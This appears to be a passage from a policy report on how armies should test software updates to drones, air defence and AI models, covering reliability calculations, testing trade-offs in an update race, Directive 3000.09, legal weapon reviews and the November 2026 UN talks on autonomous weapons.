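Scharre wants states to improve their own testing first, and then to tell each other how they test. He also wants them to issue joint declarations and stop talking about an arms race. He thinks spending on test ranges and safety research would persuade a rival more than words would. He concedes that states will keep some technical details secret and that Russia and China may not cooperate in good faith.

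A test report that reassures a rival might also show it where the weapon fails. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes how a state may prefer an arms race to an agreement if checking the agreement would reveal military secrets. Checking reveals more when inspectors can't easily tell military technology from civilian, and when the technology is built into many other systems. Both are true of much military software. States could share their test methods and keep the results secret, but then nobody else could confirm that the tests took place.

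Other proposals rely on trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, the weaker state gives up one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of leading are high, this deal prevents a race only for certain gaps between the two states. It would also be hard to apply to drones in Ukraine, where the lead changed hands in less than six months.

The model also suggests that an agreement on safety is hardest to reach between the rivals who most need it. At enmity 0.5, both teams gain from an agreement on total safety. At enmity 1, the weaker team gets nothing whether it signs or not, so it has no reason to sign.

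Recent work on AI companies is only a little more hopeful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. Racing can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews such models, reports that a high shared risk can rule out endless racing, but that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Secrecy often helped in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and it does harm here probably because firms trying to keep a bargain going need to see whether the other has broken it.

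Danzig proposes that rivals address the harms they share by agreeing on ways of reporting accidents, shared controls and common plans for emergencies. Two governments that hide every test result could still agree to call when a drone strays over a border, since both would lose from an accidental war. Such a call wouldn't make either side test more, but it could stop a fault that testing missed from starting a war.

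A state gains from finding faults that mainly hurt its own troops whether or not its rival tests, as long as its own tests finish while the weapon is still useful. It therefore doesn't need an agreement to have reason to test for these faults.

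## How much testing an update needs

An army that wants to find the faults in an update before its soldiers do has to decide how many trials to run. Suppose engineers have changed a drone's software, and they want to show that the new version works in at least a share *R* of flights. A drone that works exactly that often has a chance of *R*^*n* of getting through *n* flights without a failure. The testers choose *n* so that this chance is at most 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence they want. That gives

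*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*),

rounded up to a whole flight, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of flights that work | Confidence | Flights without a failure | Time at 20 flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 80% | 16 | 1 day |
| At least 99% | 95% | 299 | 15 days |
| At least 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | 150 days |

Five months of flying would outlast most of the changes that drone makers in Ukraine have described.

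The formula can also lead testers to reject good software. A drone that works in 95% of flights has only a 44% chance of getting through 16 without a failure, so testers who insist on a perfect record would reject it more often than not. They can allow for some failures, but then they need more flights. Showing 99% reliability takes 473 flights with one failure, instead of 299 with none.

The calculation assumes that the flights are independent of each other and resemble real use. Sixteen flights by one crew on one calm afternoon provide less evidence than sixteen spread over a month. An opponent also tries to make real use differ from the test, so a drone that made 299 flights without a failure against last month's jamming may fail on its first flight against this month's.

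### Which old results still count

The formula applies to trials of a single version, and an update creates a new one. If a drone has flown 299 times without a failure and engineers then give it a new tracking model, those flights provide little evidence about the new model. Retraining changes weights throughout a neural network, and nobody can tell from the new weights which behaviours have changed.

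The old flights are still good evidence about the motors, the battery and the radio, as long as the new software does not affect those parts (by draining the battery faster, for example). The testers can then spend most of their effort on tracking, much of it with recorded video, and fly just enough to check that the parts still work together.

Engineers can quantify this by counting each old flight as a fraction of a new one. If an old flight counts as half, the 299 flights leave 150 to do. If it counts as 80%, they leave 60. But engineers have to choose the fraction themselves, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to choose a generous one. They can partly check their choice by running both versions on the same recorded cases and counting how often the outputs differ.

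Old test results can also lose their value when people use unchanged software in a new way, as Patriot crews did in 1991 when they left the system running for days.

The Pentagon has recently tried to reuse more earlier test results, though only for weapons and sensors that defend against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 tells officials to use test results that another service or agency has already accepted. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

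This rule is sensible if officials judge "material" by what a change could do. They may be tempted to judge it by the size of the change, which is a poor guide for software. The calculation that led to the loss of a General Atomics YFQ-42A concerned only the aircraft's weight and balance.

The services rarely reuse each other's test results at present. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, imagines an Air Force program that predicts faults in aircraft engines, which the Navy wants to use for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results, because each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. Courtney is right that they should read them, but salt air and months at sea wear out a turbine differently, so the Navy would still need some trials of its own.

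### Adding testing to the race

The model in the first section gave a side an edge for *b* / (*a* + *b*) of the time, where *a* is its update cycle and *b* the opponent's countermeasure lag. Testing lengthens the update cycle. If an update takes four weeks to build and *t* weeks to test, and the opponent needs eight weeks to counter it, the share becomes 8 / (12 + *t*). Some updates don't work, so this share has to be multiplied by the chance that the update does. All the figures here are illustrative, including the chances of success:

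| Testing | Chance the update works | Edge if countered after 3 weeks | after 8 weeks | after 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 47% | 54% |
| 2 weeks | 95% | 32% | 54% | 65% |
| 8 weeks | 99% | 20% | 40% | 51% |

Two weeks of testing gives the best result in every column. The last six weeks of the long test raise the chance of success by only four points, and in the eight-week column the harm from the delay far outweighs that gain. Against a very fast opponent, two weeks of testing is barely better than none.

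One of two important assumptions is that 30% of untested updates fail. With an eight-week lag, skipping the two-week test is better if fewer than about 19% fail. A workshop that only changes radio settings may well have a failure rate below that.

The other is that a failed update wastes the whole round, as if nobody noticed the failure until the next update was due. In the first section, crews instead notice the failure at once and engineers start again. Skipping the tests is then slightly better, giving an edge 58% of the time, compared with 56% for two weeks of testing and 40% for eight weeks.

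The case for releasing untested software is strongest where failures are obvious. A crew knows within minutes if a new frequency doesn't get through. The case is much weaker for a guidance model if the video link cuts out before the drone hits anything, because combat is then a poor test of the model.

Faster testing beats both options. If the team could reach the same 95% in three days, it would have an edge 61% of the time under one assumption and 63% under the other. (No better way) therefore fails in this example under either assumption.

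The sum leaves out harm to civilians and friendly troops. A drone that drops into a field and a missile that kills a friendly pilot both count as failed updates. To account for this harm, a commander could first set the highest acceptable probability of a fatal fault, then look for the quickest tests that can show the software meets that limit. For an air defence battery, the limit would probably rule out the first row of the table, and perhaps the second.

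### Ways to test faster

Automated regression tests are the easiest way to reduce the work of testing an update. They run each new version through the cases that earlier versions handled. A computer can replay 10,000 recorded video clips overnight. Engineers can add every fault that crews find as another case, so the tests will catch it if it returns. But these tests cannot reveal a problem that nobody has recorded. If engineers use the same clips for every release, they will also eventually tune the software to those clips. To prevent this, a Pentagon testing manual that Courtney quotes requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data.

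The Pentagon's September instruction on software moves in this direction. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, it connects operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and deliver new versions, and it calls for teams to plan the tests early. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that code written by AI counts as unverified, and that a person must approve AI's changes to safety-critical functions. The same review applies to automated tests written by AI, which is useful because an AI that gets a requirement wrong in the code could repeat the error in the test.

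Simulation lets a team try, thousands of times, situations that would be too dangerous or expensive to fly. But it contains only what its builders thought to include. The X-62A's engineers could correct their simulator with flight data, but nobody can do that for a jammer the enemy has not yet used. Simulation works best for narrowing thousands of possible problems to the few dozen worth testing in flight.

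A team can also run a new version alongside the old one. Both receive the same images or radar tracks, but only the old version controls anything, and the team logs what the new one would have done. People then examine the cases where the two disagree, which might be 30 vehicles out of 1,000.

Silent running would suit air defence especially well, because every friendly aircraft that passes provides a trial without an extra test flight. A battery whose radar followed a tenth of the coalition's sorties over Iraq in 2003 would have collected about 4,100 tracks, more than the 2,995 needed to show that a new set of criteria mislabels fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000. Flights along the same few routes would count for less. Very few real enemy missiles would pass, so the log would be good evidence about false alarms but poor evidence about missed threats. It also wouldn't reveal any fault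 that the two versions share.

The method is harder to use on small attack drones because their chips may not have room for a second program, and the log is usually destroyed with the drone. Running the new version silently also doesn't test what happens when its decisions take effect, since the old version is still steering.

It also cannot show how people will react. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon test people and AI together. It cites a CNAS finding that the test pilots in DARPA's ACE programme often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. The Air Force says its safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. These accounts could both be true, since a pilot can override an AI without needing to, and some of the overrides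 may have happened outside those flights.

In a staged release, one unit gets the update before the rest. Suppose 100 of 2,000 drones get it first and each flies once. A fault that occurs in 2% of flights has an 87% chance of appearing at least once, in which case the release can be stopped before the fault reaches the other 1,900. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights would almost certainly not appear. The first unit also takes more risk than the others, and should know that.

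Staged release has a military drawback that commercial firms don't face. The opponent can start work on a countermeasure as soon as the first unit uses the new version, so two weeks with one unit may use up two of the eight weeks when the update is useful. The British held back Window in 1942 for a similar reason. Testing in a training area out of the enemy's sight avoids this problem, but the area lacks the enemy's jamming.

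Monitoring after release catches what the tests missed, including gradual loss of accuracy (drift), as when the snow melts and trucks no longer stand out against a white field. It is much more useful if crews can go back to the previous version within minutes, though the enemy may already have countered that version. Monitoring detects faults only after they happen, and it depends on people recording failures, which Ukrainian crews have little incentive to do. The Federation of American Scientists notes that there is no established view on how often to re-test a model already in use.

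All of these methods save more time if the amount of testing depends on the harm a fault could do. Courtney recommends certification in tiers. Applied to the weapons discussed so far, it might look like this:

| Change | Worst likely result | Checks before full release |
|---|---|---|
| New frequency on a small attack drone | A lost drone | A bench test and 16 flights |
| New tracking model for targets that the pilot picks | A hit on something near the target | Recorded clips, then about 30 flights under jamming |
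| New model that picks targets itself | A strike on civilians or friendly troops | The same, plus scenes with civilians and friendly vehicles, a geographic limit, legal review and staged release |
| New criteria for labelling aircraft in an air defence battery | The loss of a friendly aircraft | Simulation, thousands of friendly tracks on a silent copy, and a test with ordinary crews |

Somebody has to put each change in the right row, and people under pressure will tend to choose one too high up. Giving that job to someone outside the team that wrote the update would help. A run-time limit can move a change to a safer row only if an instrument can measure the harm, such as flying outside an agreed area.

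### Models that do many jobs

General-purpose language models such as Claude or ChatGPT are harder to test because engineers can't list everything they will have to do, as they can for a tracking model. Staff may ask the same language model to summarise a report and to rank targets, and good performance on one task is little evidence of good performance on the other. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon's habit of "test now, deploy forever" is obsolete because these models do many tasks and change constantly.

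Suppose a headquarters uses a model for 50 kinds of task and wants 95% confidence that it is at least 99% reliable on each. That takes 14,950 checked answers. At five minutes per answer, the checking would take eight people about a month. A team of eight, which is tiny for an organisation the size of the Pentagon, could therefore just about keep up if vendors released one new model a month.

Staffing is therefore not the main difficulty. Testers first have to find out what the 50 tasks are, and staff will add new ones as soon as the test ends. Testers also need to know the right answers, which is simple for the range of a missile but hard for a legal justification, where two competent lawyers may disagree. And when a vendor replaces the whole model, the old test results may no longer apply to any part of it.

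Current models would also fail many of these tests. In the benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite, leading models invented answers about things that do not exist up to 94% of the time. In a target list, a made-up fact about a real building would be even worse. A failed test would still be useful, because staff would learn which tasks not to give the model.

The order to deploy new models within 30 days leaves little time for this. But Courtney reports that getting an authority to operate takes three to six months or longer in all three services he examined. Testers could do much of their work while that paperwork is under way, so here too (Bottleneck) is false.

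Kane and Chaudhry add that rushing an evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it. They also note that NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum, calls for reliable AI without naming an office to ensure it or funding the work. The Federation of American Scientists suggests doubling a $10 million testing and research budget. The added $10 million is about the price of 2,000 attack drones at $5,000 each.

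### What American rules require after a change

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, the directive does not ban such weapons. A drone with target lock counts as semi-autonomous, because the pilot chooses the target. The directive covers only weapons, so it probably does not apply to software that only advises people, such as Maven.

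Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks are among the exceptions, and a Patriot battery firing automatically at ballistic missiles probably qualifies as one.

A modified weapon has to go through both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved. Countermeasures could matter a great deal for rapid updates, which are often made to beat a new one. A drone approved for use against one kind of jamming might need new approval each time the enemy changes its jamming, but most updates could go ahead without it if officials had approved the drone for a wide range of jamming and seen tests across that range. The directive does not define how large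 a "substantial" difference is, so a programme that wants to update quickly later has good reason to test broadly at the start.

The testing rules apply more widely than the approvals, covering semi-autonomous weapons too, however the department buys them. After the first operational test, any change must be tested to show that critical safety features have not got worse. This is in effect a regression test, and the directive calls for automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

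Deeper changes need more testing. The directive distinguishes between a weapon's operating states and the table of which state can follow which. A drone's states might be searching, waiting for confirmation, attacking and returning. A new state needs its own tests, and a change to the table may require a new operational test. An update that makes the drone search more efficiently might need only an overnight test run, while one that lets it go from searching to attacking without waiting for confirmation could need weeks on a range with ordinary crews.

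The directive favours speed more than its critics might expect. Before a weapon is fielded, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals, but that waiver does not cover the testing rules. In practice, the limit on re-testing may be staffing, because the directive leaves much of it to the shrunken DOT&E.

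Outsiders can't tell how often an update has triggered a new approval. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

### The revision, and Congress

NSPM-11's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. No revised text has come to light, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the department is supposed to review the directive every year after the update.

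A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks to American troops and allies if a rapid revision speeds up fielding, compresses testing, or curtails commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees a different problem, which is that people do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. That disagreement matters for software updates because, if a revision moved the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, the same software change could need six senior approvals under one definition and none under the other.

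Some members of Congress want to put the rules into law. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would require review and verification of autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has put rules on both into its draft of the annual defence bill, while the more limited House version would direct the Pentagon to update its directive. According to the article, final passage is uncertain.

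The two drafts differ more than they appear to, because the Barrier Removal Board could probably waive a testing rule in a directive but not one in an act of Congress.

### Legal reviews of changed weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia, Ukraine and China are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of new weapons under its own rules.

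The article refers to a "new" weapon and does not mention updates. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has long advised that a weapon needs a new review if a modification changes its function. On paper, the American directive goes further, requiring a legal review of any intended modification to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, not only those that change its function.

A lawyer can review a conventional shell by looking at its design and effects, but to review software that picks targets, the lawyer also needs to know how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and in what conditions, which only testing can show. The review of the old version relied on the old error rates. If an update doubles the errors in rain, the earlier legal opinion may no longer hold, even though the warhead and the mission are the same. Cutting the tests would leave lawyers without the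 error rates they need to review the update.

The legal reviews also take time. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum calls for them to be finished within ten days of the lawyers receiving the information they need. In the illustrative race, ten days of legal review after a two-week test lowers the share of time with an edge from 54% to 49%, which is only slightly better than releasing the update untested. Lawyers could avoid most of this delay by approving in advance a range of changes and a maximum error rate. They would then need to review only updates outside that range, much as the directive requires new senior approval only for some changes. This works only if somebody measures the error rate of every version.

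### The UN conference of November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its review conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it and make recommendations on its legal nature. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks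 fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings earlier in the week were also cancelled because Russia objected over procedure.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the talks had gone on for more than ten years without a mandate to write an instrument, but in October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations.

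For updates, much will depend on what the experts write about changes to a weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that several states at the experts' March session pressed for binding language on human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Under such a ban, states would need tests to show that a weapon was predictable, and they would have to show this again for each new targeting model. An instrument that covered only weapons as first fielded would miss most of what engineers now change. A drone team that releases a new version every four weeks will release about 26 in the experts' two years.
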